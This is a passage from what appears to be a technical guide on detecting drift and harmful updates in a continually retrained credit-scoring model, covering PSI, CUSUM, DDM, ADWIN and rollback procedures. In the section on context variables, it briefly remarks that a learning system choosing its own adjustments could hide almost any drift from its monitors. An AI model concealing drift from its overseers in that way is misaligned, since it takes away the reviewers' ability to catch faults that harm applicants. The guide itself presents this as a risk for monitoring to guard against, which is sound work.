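Credit risk departments mostly use the *population stability index* (PSI). If q is a band's share in the reference and p its share now,

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and more than 0.25 a substantial one. PSI becomes infinite when a band is empty in one set but not the other, which happens most easily in small samples.

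### Why PSI and chi-square disagree

Suppose incomes move from 50/30/20% to 40/30/30%. The middle band contributes nothing, so

PSI = (−0.10 × ln 0.8) + (0.10 × ln 1.5) = 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063,

which is comfortably under the warning line. With 2,000 applications and a fixed reference, the lender expected 1,000 people in the low band and got 800, and it expected 400 in the high band and got 600:

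X² = 200²/1,000 + 200²/400 = 40 + 100 = 140.

On 2 degrees of freedom, chance would produce a value that large with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻³¹.

PSI and the chi-square test disagree because X² grows with the number of applications and PSI does not. With 20 applications in the same proportions, PSI would still be 0.063, but X² would be an unremarkable 1.4. PSI measures how large the change is, and the chi-square test measures how easily chance could explain it. The lender's applicants have changed, but by an amount usually considered minor.

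Du Pisanie and colleagues cite a proof that a rescaled PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution when nothing has changed. If the reference is fixed, the rescaled value is PSI multiplied by the number of applications. With three bands and 2,000 applications, any PSI above 5.99/2,000 = 0.003 is therefore significant at the 5% level. The customary threshold of 0.1 corresponds to the 5% level only for a batch of about 60 applications.

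In very large samples, significance tests react to trivial changes. In an example from the same review, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, and the KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%. The reviewers propose an *effect size* that ignores the sample size. It divides each band's change by √(q(1 − q)) and averages the results, weighting each by q. They suggest a warning line of 0.1. The change in the share of men scores 0.01, but the lender's income shift scores 0.15. The two measures of size put the income shift on opposite sides of their warning lines because both lines are conventions.

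None of these numbers measures harm. Suppose 14% of low earners, 7% of middle earners and 4.5% of high earners default, and the lender approves the same share of each band. The income shift that triggers the chi-square alarm then lowers the overall default rate from 10% to about 9% and raises the average profit per loan from €70 to €92.

### Testing whole applications

Tests that check one feature at a time miss changes in how features combine. For example, if low earners start asking for large loans and high earners for small ones, the distributions of income and loan size can both stay the same.

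*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole cases using a *kernel*, a formula that scores how similar two cases are. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two old cases, plus the average between two new cases, minus twice the average between an old and a new one. For the income bands, the simplest kernel scores 1 for the same band and 0 otherwise. Two old applicants match with probability 0.38, two new ones with probability 0.34, and an old and a new one with probability 0.35, so the squared MMD is 0.38 + 0.34 − 0.70 = 0.02. An analyst can test whether this is more than chance by shuffling the labels "old" and "new" many times, recalculating each time, and comparing the results with 0.02. For real applications, the kernel usually depends on the distance between cases, and a poor choice of distance can hide a change. The calculation also compares every pair of cases, so computing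 time grows with the square of the sample size.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new. If it does better than chance on cases it has not seen, the two sets differ. In the income example, the best possible classifier labels low earners "old" and high earners "new", which is right 55% of the time. On 2,000 unseen cases, half old and half new, that is about 4.5 standard errors above chance. The classifier can also pick out the applications that look most unlike the old ones, so that staff can read them. The main weakness of this approach is that some of the data must be used for training. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, also warns against including features that always rise with time, such as an application number, because they let the classifier separate any two periods, even when nothing relevant has changed.

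In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these approaches on two image datasets with simulated changes, including noise, rotation and missing classes. The best method ran KS tests on the output probabilities of the model already trained to label the images, rather than on the images themselves. It detected 47% of the shifts from 100 new images and 79% from 10,000. With the same numbers of images, the classifier that told old images from new ones detected 21% and 67%.

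The lender could likewise test the distribution of its model's risk scores. But a model that updates every week gives different scores to the same applicants, so the lender has to score both sets of applicants with one frozen reference model. Scores also leave out any information the model doesn't use. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) point out in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* that some of this information may become important after the change.

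### Hundreds of features

If the lender tests 300 features at the 5% level every week, it can expect 15 false alarms a week. As with repeated looks, the lender can divide the permitted error among the tests (the *Bonferroni correction*), so a feature triggers an alarm only if its p-value is at most 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. The chance of any false alarm that week is then at most 5%, however the features depend on one another.

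The correction makes the tests less sensitive. For a feature that half of all applicants have, such as owning a home, a single uncorrected weekly test flags a change when the share is about 2.2 percentage points from its reference. With the correction, the threshold rises to 4.2 points for the full batch and 13.3 points for the smaller group's 200 applicants. Extending the correction to all 52 weeks of a year raises the full-batch threshold only to about 5.2 points, so the number of applications affects sensitivity much more than the number of tests.

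The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the 300 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/300, and flags the first k features. If ten features have p-values of 0.0015, it flags all ten, while Bonferroni flags none. The procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features to 5%, provided that the tests are independent or related in certain ways. This suits a team that investigates a weekly list of suspicious features, but Bonferroni is safer if a single alarm stops the updates.

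Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that testing each feature separately with KS tests, even with the strict Bonferroni correction, worked about as well as testing all features together with MMD.

### How long a window to test

The lender also has to choose how many recent weeks to compare with the reference. Suppose the share of homeowners rises by 4 points for one week and then returns to normal. A test on that week's applications has a 95% chance of detecting the rise. A test on the latest four weeks has a 43% chance, because averaging over four weeks dilutes the rise to 1 point. If the share rises by 1 point and stays there, the one-week test has about a one-in-seven chance of detecting it each week, and the four-week test has a 43% chance once all four weeks come after the rise. The lender can run both if it counts them as two tests in its correction for multiple testing.

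Some detectors adjust the window themselves. *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) reports that, in experiments on business process logs, adaptive windows gave better accuracy and shorter delays than fixed ones. But *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) describes a problem that no choice of window removes. In its example, a measurement's average climbs in steps from 0 to 10. If an analyst splits the period in the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by about 5, half the real change between start and end. If the split moves towards one end, the average on that side describes that end better, but the other average describes its end worse.

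When the window slides forward one application at a time, consecutive tests share nearly all their data. Cobb and Van Looveren show that a monitor that applies an ordinary test threshold at every step can raise false alarms orders of magnitude less often than its nominal rate, which makes it less sensitive to real changes. The lender has plenty of data from before release, so it can use them to simulate thousands of years without drift, run the whole monitor on each, and choose the threshold that gives the number of false alarms it is willing to investigate.

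### Fixed and rolling references

Comparing new applications only with recent ones can miss drift, even though the lender refits its model on recent data. If the reference data are updated along with the model, they come to include the drift that the comparison is supposed to reveal.

Suppose the shift from 50/30/20% to 40/30/30% happens in equal steps over a year and then continues at the same pace. The table gives PSI without sampling noise.

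| Weeks of drift | Income bands now | PSI against the release data | PSI against the previous 52 weeks | PSI against the previous week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 45/30/25% | 0.016 | 0.009 | below 0.0001 |
| 52 | 40/30/30% | 0.063 | 0.016 | below 0.0001 |
| 104 | 30/30/40% | 0.241 | 0.015 | below 0.0001 |

PSI computed against the fixed reference crosses 0.1 after about 66 weeks. PSI computed against the previous 52 weeks levels off below 0.02 while the drift continues, because that reference moves with the data, about half a year behind.

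Even a more sensitive test barely detects gradual change when the reference data are only a week old. A chi-square test comparing each week's 2,000 applications with the previous week's sets off an alarm in about 5.2% of weeks, compared with 5% if nothing were changing. Against the release data, the same test has about an even chance of setting off an alarm in week 10 and a 95% chance by week 18.

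The lender can also look for a trend without choosing a reference. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, explain that drift is mathematically equivalent to statistical dependence between the data and time. The lender could therefore fit a straight line to the weekly share of high earners. After 13 weeks, the slope in this example would typically be about three standard errors from zero.

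With a fixed reference, by contrast, the alarm keeps sounding every week after the lender has investigated and accepted a lasting change, which may hide the next change. Oda's monitor avoids this by replacing its reference after every alarm. Each replacement starts a new test with its own risk of a false alarm. Oda notes that limiting false alarms over the system's lifetime therefore requires ever smaller error allowances for later restarts.

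Automatic replacement also lets the system accept gradual drift without anyone reviewing the total change. In the example, the lender would get an alarm roughly every two months, each for a change of a percentage point or two, and might never notice that the share of high earners had doubled in two years. It would be safer for risk staff to approve each new reference and keep the release data as a permanent second reference. Comparing each week's data with the previous week's is still useful for catching sudden faults, such as the partner firm's income error.

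### What comparisons of detectors have found

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then inserted a change at a random point. They ran 50 trials for each dataset and type of change, with 14 detectors. Most of the detectors monitored the model's error rate, but ABCD(X) monitored only the inputs. For sudden changes, ABCD(X) ranked first on every dataset when the team scrambled the order of the features. When the team altered the labels instead, its average rank was 13.1 out of 14, as expected for a detector that does not use labels.

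ABCD(X) also did badly when the team removed every case in which one feature was above its median, with an average rank of 12.7. A general input monitor can evidently miss a large change in a single feature, so it does not replace feature-by-feature tests. Most detectors also did worse on gradual changes than on sudden ones. Shuffling the data removes seasonal patterns and trends, so changes may well be harder to detect in live data than in these trials.

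In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured false alarms over 30 simulated days of census data with no drift. With an alarm threshold of 0.2 and ten bands per feature, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 12 days with 150, and on fewer than 2 with 200. Sampling noise explains much of this, since chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18 with ten bands and 50 cases. When Singh shifted people's ages by up to 20 years, the KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the drift days and the classifier on up to 46%, while MMD with its default kernel detected almost nothing. However, a shift in one numerical feature is close to ideal for the KS test, and MMD may have done poorly because the other 13 features stayed the same.

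Singh's results on the Bonferroni correction are unreliable. Singh reports a substantial drop in false alarms, but the counts in the detailed results are the same with and without the correction. The stated threshold is also wrong. For 14 features, it should be 0.0036, not 0.007.

Gower-Winter and colleagues question whether detectors help a model adapt. On 11 real data streams, they compared models that reset when a detector raised an alarm with *random forests* (combinations of many decision trees) retrained at fixed intervals. The forests did much better, but mainly because they were stronger models. A fairer comparison used a forest that replaces its weak trees when it detects drift. This forest had the best median rank of all the methods when it could learn after every case, but one of the plain forests beat it on all 11 streams when both updated on the same schedule.

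*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence that detectors which raise more alarms tend to produce better models, up to a point. More alarms mean more retraining on fresh data, so higher accuracy doesn't prove that a detector found real drift. A lender that retrains every week anyway has little use for input tests as a trigger for retraining. The tests are more useful for finding broken data feeds and for showing when applicants no longer resemble those used to validate the model.

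### Harmless shifts and expected changes

Many of the shifts that tests detect are harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although researchers had assumed the split was random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold for the 784 pixels, but the team's check for harm classified the shift as harmless. In another test, they trained a model on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. The detectors flagged the change, but the model's accuracy did not fall.

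Reacting to a harmless shift can waste scarce labels. When only the inputs changed in a simulation by Oda, retraining on 2,000 newly labelled cases raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. After one kind of concept drift, retraining raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862. A classifier that compared old and new inputs detected the harmless change within 1,000 cases but missed every concept change, so a lender that retrained only when it raised an alarm would have updated at the wrong times.

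To check whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues obtain true labels for a small number of cases that look most unlike the old data and measure the model's accuracy on them. Loan outcomes come too late for this, so the lender would have to use expert reviews of the unusual applications instead.

Another option is a monitor that adjusts for changes in the inputs before it raises an alarm. *WATCH* (2025) tests one on data from a medical expenditure survey, using a model that predicts ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After the inputs changed, the ranges contained the true value more often than before, yet a standard monitor raised an alarm. The monitor that adjusted for the change narrowed the ranges and did not raise an alarm.

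Cobb and Van Looveren argue that users should be able to specify in advance which changes a monitor ignores. They describe a model that identifies skin lesions in a clinic where patients' ages vary with the time of day. Its training data cover all ages, so the monitor should ignore a morning full of older patients but still detect a faulty camera. In their approach, the user names a *context variable*, here age, and the monitor flags only differences that a change in that variable cannot explain.

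The lender could do this with its student applicants. Suppose under-25s normally make up 10% of applicants but 20% every September, and their incomes are split 80/15/5% across the bands. Even if incomes within each age group stay the same, the overall split moves from 50/30/20% to about 53/28/18% in September. On 2,000 applications, X² is about 9.1, enough to trigger an alarm. If the lender first reweights the reference to contain 20% under-25s, the expected split matches the new one, so there is no alarm. The test would still react if the young applicants' own incomes changed.

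The adjustment works only for groups that the reference covers well, and it hides any change the lender has declared normal. If fraudsters invent students with plausible incomes, the adjusted test will treat the extra applications as part of the September rush. Risk staff should therefore choose the context variables before the season starts and cap the adjustment, for example at 25% of applications coming from under-25s. A learning system that could choose its own context variables could hide almost any drift by adjusting for it.

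## Tracking errors after release and finding their cause

The lender needs loan outcomes to tell whether its predictions have become worse, because input tests cannot show this. Even when outcomes show that errors have risen, the lender still has to find out whether the cause was a change in the world or an update to the model.

### Test-then-train evaluation

A fixed test set ages, and a model that keeps learning may absorb every new case into its training data. *Test-then-train* evaluation, also known as *prequential* evaluation, gets around both problems by using each new case twice in a fixed order. The model predicts, the outcome arrives, the evaluator records the error, and only then does the model train on the case. If e is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the running error after n cases is

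P_n = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_n) / n

An error rate averaged over the whole history hides a recent rise in errors. After 100,000 loans with a 5% error rate, 1,000 loans at 8% raise the overall rate only to 5.03%. Evaluators therefore average over recent cases only or give older cases less weight. Multiplying all earlier weights by 0.999 at each new case gives the average an effective window of roughly 1,000 cases.

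Waiting 12 months for every default would make a monitor very slow, so from here on the lender counts a loan as bad if the borrower defaults within six months. Normally 5% of borrowers do. The model has gone through 26 updates by the time such an outcome is final, so the lender can use the outcome to test both the version that originally scored the applicant, using the logged score, and the incumbent, by having it score the same applicant again. Both tests are fair as long as neither version trained on that loan before scoring it.

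### CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page published *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, in 1954 as a tool for quality control. The user names a normal error rate and a higher rate worth detecting. For the lender, an error is an approved loan that goes bad, and the two rates are 5% and 8%. Each outcome x then earns a score ℓ(x), the logarithm of how much more probable it is at 8% than at 5%:

ℓ(default) = ln(0.08 / 0.05) = 0.470

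ℓ(repayment) = ln(0.92 / 0.95) = −0.032

As *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (2015) sets out, the sum C starts at 0, never falls below 0, and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a threshold h:

C_n = max(0, C_{n−1} + ℓ(x_n)), alarm when C_n > h

This is the logarithm of the bettor's capital described earlier, except that the capital resets to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The bettor therefore no longer has losses to win back after a long quiet period, but the lender loses the 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

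While 5% of borrowers default, the sum falls by an average of 0.007 per loan and stays near zero. At 8%, it rises by an average of 0.08 × 0.470 − 0.92 × 0.032 ≈ 0.0081 per loan. With a threshold of 5, the alarm goes off after roughly 5/0.0081, or 620, outcomes. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives this formula as a first approximation. The formula leaves out the floor at zero, which cancels some early decreases, so the average for a sum that starts at zero is closer to 520.

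Either way, the lender grants that many loans in less than a week, but they take six months to mature, so the alarm comes almost 27 weeks after the change. The smaller group gets about 100 loans a week, so collecting 620 outcomes takes six weeks on top of the six-month wait.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms. Their frequency is usually measured by the *average run length*, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. With a threshold of 5, the lender's average run length is about 24,000 outcomes, or one false alarm every 24 weeks. The run length grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. Raising the threshold to 7 adds about 250 outcomes to the delay but reduces false alarms to about one every three and a half years.

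According to *Quickest change detection for UAV-based sensing* (2025), Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay for a given run length. The proof assumes that the user knows the distributions before and after the change, but the lender only guessed the second. If the true default rate rises to 12%, the alarm takes fewer than 180 outcomes. If the rate rises to 6%, the sum still tends to fall, and the alarm takes about 3,000 outcomes, when a chance cluster of defaults pushes the sum over the threshold.

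### The Drift Detection Method

The *Drift Detection Method* (DDM) needs no guess at the new error rate. After i outcomes it calculates the error rate p_i and its standard error, s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i), and stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) gives the two alarm levels:

Warning: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min

Drift: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

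If the data stay stable, a learning model's error should fall as examples accumulate, so DDM relies on the idea that a significant rise suggests something has changed (*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, 2017). *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) describes how DDM starts to build a new model at the warning level while the old one stays in service, and gives the suggested significance levels of 5% for a warning and 0.3% for drift. Those levels hold for a single check, but DDM checks after every outcome, so false alarms are more common than those percentages imply.

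Suppose the lender has recorded 10,000 normal outcomes when the rate rises to 8%. Chance fluctuations aside, DDM reaches the warning level after about 800 more outcomes and the drift level after about 1,700. With 100,000 normal outcomes on record, it would need about 4,800 more to reach the drift level, because the new bad loans are averaged into a longer record.

*From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists variants that address such weaknesses. RDDM counters the loss of sensitivity after long stable periods, and EDDM tracks the distance between consecutive errors. DDM-OCI is for rare outcomes, where a model can have a low error rate by never predicting them. It tracks *recall*, the share of actual rare cases that the model identifies. The lender can't calculate recall for defaults, because it has no outcomes for refused applicants.

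### ADWIN

*ADWIN*, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent outcomes and adjusts its length. It cuts the window at many points into an older part with n₀ outcomes and a newer part with n₁, and compares their error rates. If the difference is too large at any cut, it discards the oldest outcomes. A common version uses this condition:

|μ_old − μ_new| > √((2/m) × σ² × ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) × ln(2/δ′)

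Here m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁), σ² is the variance of the errors in the window, and δ′ is the permitted false alarm rate at each check divided by the length of the window. With a permitted false alarm rate of 5% and 10,000 normal outcomes in the window, ADWIN reacts to the rise in the error rate from 5% to 8% after about 2,600 outcomes.

CUSUM is faster in this example largely because the lender supplied both rates, and the three methods have different false alarm rates, so the figures can't be used to rank them. ADWIN's advantage is that users don't have to choose a target rate or the sizes of the windows to compare. After ADWIN cuts its window, the remaining window also shows roughly when the change began, which helps the lender decide which loans to use for retraining.

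### Testing for a harmful rise in risk

The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas described earlier has the tolerance built into its hypotheses. Let R_S be the model's expected loss on data like those used before release, R_T its expected loss on live data, and ε the largest acceptable rise:

H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε

H₁: R_T > R_S + ε

An alarm is triggered when the lower bound on R_T exceeds the upper bound on R_S by more than ε. If H₀ is true, this can happen only when at least one bound is wrong. The upper bound is wrong with probability at most δ_S, and the lower bound is ever wrong with probability at most δ_T, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. The user can also define a harmful rise as a percentage of the original risk, or set a fixed ceiling on the error rate.

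One simulation estimated the original error from 1,000 held-out cases, treated a rise of 5 percentage points as harmful, and sampled up to 2,000 new cases in batches of 50. It varied how common one of two overlapping classes was among the new cases. With tighter confidence bounds, the test caught more harmful changes and needed fewer cases.

They then distorted handwritten digits in several ways and fed them to a network trained on clean ones. Shifting the digits within the image was the only distortion that consistently raised the network's error by more than the permitted 10%, even though it looks to a person like one of the least harmful. In a third experiment, a model gave each photograph a set of labels meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. Of three densities of artificial fog, only the thickest consistently raised the share of sets missing the right label by more than 5 percentage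 points.

When the error rate drifts, R_T becomes the average risk since monitoring began, so a long-running monitor is slow to detect a new rise. Suppose the lender has 50,000 outcomes at 5% and tolerates a rise of 2 points. If the rate jumps to 8%, the average since release exceeds 7% only after another 100,000 outcomes, almost two years of lending. Starting new tests at regular intervals keeps the monitor sensitive but provides only the weaker guarantee described earlier.

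### Outcomes that arrive late

The order in which outcomes arrive can mislead any of these monitors. The lender learns of a month-two default immediately, but it can count a loan as good only after month six. If it feeds outcomes to CUSUM as they arrive, the first outcomes from every week's loans are all defaults. If it counts every loan as good until it defaults, new loans look safer than they are. With defaults spread evenly over time, three-month-old loans would show a 2.5% default rate, and a fast-growing lender would seem to be improving. The lender can avoid both errors by entering each week's loans together, once all of them have reached the same age.

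A shorter deadline gives an earlier but noisier warning. About 1.7% of borrowers normally default within two months. If the change raises early and later defaults in the same proportion, this rate rises to 2.7%, and a CUSUM tuned to those two rates needs about 1,900 outcomes to detect the increase. Collecting them takes two weeks of lending plus two months of waiting, so the alarm comes after about 11 weeks instead of 27. The early monitor misses a change that affects only later payments, so the lender should run both monitors.

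### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

However long the lender waits, it cannot observe whether refused applicants would have repaid. After an update, the model can start refusing good borrowers without changing the default rate among approved loans. The lender's only direct evidence of this comes from the small random sample of applicants it approves even though the model would have refused them, 20 a week in the earlier example.

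Suppose a quarter of these borrowers normally default, and the share falls to 20% because the model now refuses safer people. After 13 weeks the sample contains 260 loans, and the standard error of its default rate is 2.7 percentage points. After 26 weeks the standard error is 1.9 points, and the fall begins to be distinguishable from chance. So this check needs half a year of loans, plus the time for them to mature, to find an error that affects half of all applicants. Sampling more loans each week would find the error sooner but cost more.

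### Estimating errors without labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan AI Research (2024) proposed a monitor that needs no live outcomes. It uses a second model, the *error estimator*, trained to predict the size of the main model's error from the inputs. The estimator can be quite inaccurate, as long as it separates cases with large errors from the rest.

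The team next uses labelled data to choose two cut-offs, one for what counts as a large true error and one for which predicted errors to flag. They search for the pair that catches as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. In production, the monitor uses a confidence sequence to track the share of cases flagged, and subtracts the share of false flags found during calibration.

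Suppose the estimator flagged 10% of the lender's past applicants, with 8% of applicants flagged correctly for large errors and 2% flagged falsely. If it now flags 15%, and false flags are still at most 2% of applicants, then at least 13% of applicants have large errors. The monitor raises an alarm once the evidence for such a rise exceeds the margins allowed for chance.

The guarantee against false alarms therefore depends on the assumption that false flags are no more common in production than in the calibration data. An influx of students could violate this assumption. If the estimator flags people with short credit histories and the students repay reliably, the extra flags are all false. When Amoukou and colleagues checked the assumption against known outcomes, it held in only about half of their cases, though where it failed, the excess of false flags was often below 1 percentage point.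 A lender can't make this check without knowing whether its borrowers repaid.

The team tested the monitor on four tabular datasets, including one on home-equity credit, by leaving groups of cases out of the training data and gradually bringing them back. The monitor detected 83% of harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, when given the predicted errors directly, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data, with models trained in one state in 2014 and applied to other states and later years, the new monitor detected 48% of harmful changes, while the test with predicted errors detected 1%.

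The estimator would miss the closed factory from the first section because, as Cobb and Van Looveren point out, no summary of the inputs alone can identify such a change. Weekly updates are another problem, because the estimator learned the weak spots of an earlier version of the model and the current version may have different ones.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, criticise label-free methods for relying on assumptions that users can hardly verify. Their method uses a few true labels at every step to correct an error estimate based on a larger number of synthetic labels from a helper model. Suppose the helper's labels imply a 6% error rate on 1,000 new cases. On 100 cases with true labels, the helper's labels imply 7% and the true labels 9%. The helper understates the error rate by 2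 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8%. A poor helper makes this estimate noisier, but it is still right on average.

In a test with increasingly noisy images, the true error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the version using only true labels raised one at about step 800. A label-free method raised none during the experiment. The gain over true labels alone was modest, and the team allowed a false alarm rate of up to 25%. The true labels must also come from the same period as the unlabelled cases. The lender's labels arrive six months late, so it would need quick expert reviews of a random sample, and the guarantee would then cover disagreement with the experts instead of defaults.

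### What a frozen reference model reveals

An alarm from any of these monitors does not show its cause. The lender can narrow down the cause by scoring the same matured loans with both the live model and the frozen reference model. Suppose both models had an accuracy of 0.75 at release, measured by the metric used in the lender's accuracy limit.

| Frozen model now | Live model now | Likely explanation |
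|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | The world or the data feed changed, and the updates have not helped |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | An update damaged the live model |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | The world changed, and the updates have kept up |
| 0.72 | 0.70 | The world changed, and the updates made matters worse |

The first row needs another check, because a broken input field also harms both models. Input tests may find the broken field. The lender can also run a stored set of old applications through the frozen model every week. If the scores change, someone has altered the software around the model.

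### When the live model chooses the evidence

The comparison is flawed because the live model determines which loans are made. Suppose that the two models would each approve 1,000 applicants in a week, and that 900 of these applicants are the same. Of these 900, 35 default. Each model would also approve 100 applicants whom the other would refuse, and 15 of each 100 would default. Both models therefore have a true default rate of 5%.

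The lender follows the live model, so its records include the 15 defaults that the frozen model would have avoided but not the 15 it would have caused. Among recorded loans that the frozen model would have approved, the default rate is 35/900, or 3.9%. The live model's rate is 5%, so the lender might roll back a sound update. The bias reverses if the lender instead counts wrong decisions on the 100 loans it made that the frozen model would have refused. The live model was wrong on the 15 that defaulted, and the frozen model would have been wrong on the 85 that were repaid.

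A lender's decisions can also change what borrowers do. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) relays the argument that an effective model should affect the real world, so a shift in the data may show that the model is working. If the live model's scores lead the lender to offer risky applicants smaller loans, more of them will repay. The frozen model still predicts that they will default, so it looks worse than it was.

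For a cleaner comparison, the lender can let the frozen model decide a random 5% of applications, which gives it about 50 loans a week. If 5% of its borrowers default and 8% of the live model's do, the difference reaches about three standard errors after ten weeks of loans, once those loans have matured. Because the lender assigns applicants at random, neither model selects the cases used to test the other. The drawback is that an ageing model decides some people's applications, so the lender needs to limit how long the comparison runs.

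### Choosing a response

| Response | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze: stop updates and keep the incumbent | The cause is unknown, or the data may be corrupt | The incumbent ages, and any fault it already has remains |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Only the live model has worsened | If the world changed, the earlier version may be worse |
| Retrain | Both models have worsened and the data are sound | There may be too few recent outcomes to learn from |
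| Call a person | The evidence conflicts, or a legal limit is at stake | Investigation is slow, and false alarms use up staff time |

Freezing the model's updates is a sensible first step because the lender can reverse it easily and it stops a fault from spreading into new versions. If the current model may be harming applicants, staff should also take over the affected decisions while they investigate.

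Before a rollback, the lender has to find the version that caused the problem, and 26 updates may have gone by since the loans in question. It can score the same newly matured loans with archived versions to find where the gap to the frozen model first appeared. If the gap persisted in later versions, a binary search takes about five runs. If many small losses added up, no single version caused the problem, and the lender has to go back further.

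Retraining is a limited remedy. *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift* (2021) warns that a false alarm wastes resources and leads to a wrong adaptation. Even after a correct alarm, the lender has only about 620 outcomes from the new conditions, around 50 of them defaults. A refit on the latest 12 months would mix these with some 51,000 older loans and barely change the model. A refit on the new loans alone would rely on those 50 or so defaults. Until more outcomes arrive, a person may do better to tighten the approval cut-off within the limits of the change plan.

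### How retraining can deepen a fault

Suppose the partner firm that sends monthly income in the annual-income field now supplies 30% of applications. At first the error affects only that firm's customers, who all seem to have low incomes. The lender's other applicants still get sensible decisions.

The error affects more applicants once the model trains on these records. In the earlier income example, half of all applicants had low incomes, and 14% of them defaulted, compared with 7% of middle earners and 4.5% of high earners. The error moves 30% of the middle and high earners into the low band, which lowers that band's apparent default rate from 14% to 12.2%, assuming that the lender approves the same share of each band. The refitted model then underestimates the risk of low earners from every source and rates the partner's high earners at 12.2% instead of 4.5%.

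As more low earners receive loans they can't repay, defaults rise and the monitor raises an alarm. If the alarm triggers another refit on the same records, the model learns the error again. Repairing the feed doesn't end the problem, because the corrupted records stay in the 12-month training window and the repaired inputs no longer match what the model has learned.

A monitor that restarts after each retrain can then hide the fault. DDM, for example, would set a new minimum from the damaged model's error rate and compare later errors against it. The lender can prevent this by keeping the original baseline and the frozen model through every retrain. The delay in outcomes helps here, because the partner's records reach the training data only after six months. If input tests find the error before then, the lender can correct or exclude the faulty records before the model trains on them.

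## Deciding whether an update may replace the current model

Loan outcomes take half a year to reveal a bad update, and the lender uses that update or its successors in the meantime. The update gate therefore has to compare each candidate with the current model before the candidate makes any decisions. An update can raise the average score and still do harm, so comparing averages is not enough.

### What an average can hide

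Suppose the lender tests both models on 1,000 past cases with known outcomes. The incumbent gets 800 right and the candidate 810. The candidate may have corrected ten errors and changed nothing else, or it may have corrected 60 and made 50 new ones. A *negative flip* is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is

P(candidate wrong | incumbent right)

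This is 0 in one version of the example and 50/800, or 6.3%, in the other, although the averages are identical.

Flips are common even in updates that clearly improve a model. The preprint *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of open language models. The five main updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On a small set of programming problems, the analysis of each update covered 43 to 125 that the old version had solved, and the new version failed 10 to 17 of them.

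Sheng and Lu also tried to predict flips, so that the riskiest 10% of requests could be sent to the old model. No warning signal worked best for every task and update. Only one of the three cases they discuss in detail showed a clear net gain (1.8 points), because sending requests to the old model also loses correct answers from the new one.

An update can also harm just one *slice*, a predefined part of the traffic such as a region, product or demographic group. If the candidate's accuracy falls by 6 points for the smaller group's 200 applicants and rises by 1 point for the lender's other 1,800, overall accuracy still rises by 0.3 points. Checking each slice separately reveals this loss but doesn't replace counting flips, because gains and losses can cancel within a slice too.

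### Shadow running, limited release and fallback

Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes how the company releases models in stages. A candidate first runs in shadow mode. Shadow tests covered more than 75% of Uber's critical online uses of machine learning when the article was written. A candidate that passes moves to a canary release. If error rates, response times or processor use cross a threshold, the platform automatically restores the last good version.

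These signals appear quickly, so they help catch faults such as crashes or a slower service. They would not show the lender that a candidate approves the wrong people. Uber's fully automatic shadow test has a similar limit, since it mainly looks for changes in the distribution of predictions. Such a change shows that the candidate differs from the current model, but not which is right.

A limited release can measure performance directly if it is large enough. In an example about automated feature releases, Uber estimated that ruling out a 3% drop in a metric with 90% confidence would take about 18,000 users, counting those with and without the new feature. The lender would need nine weeks to receive that many applications, and would then have to wait for the loans to mature.

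When the evidence is insufficient to justify an update, the lender should fall back to the current model. To do this, it needs the exact version of that model, including the approval cut-off and the software that prepares the inputs. The current model needs no test against itself because the difference is zero by definition, but this doesn't make it a good model.

### No sign of harm is not proof of safety

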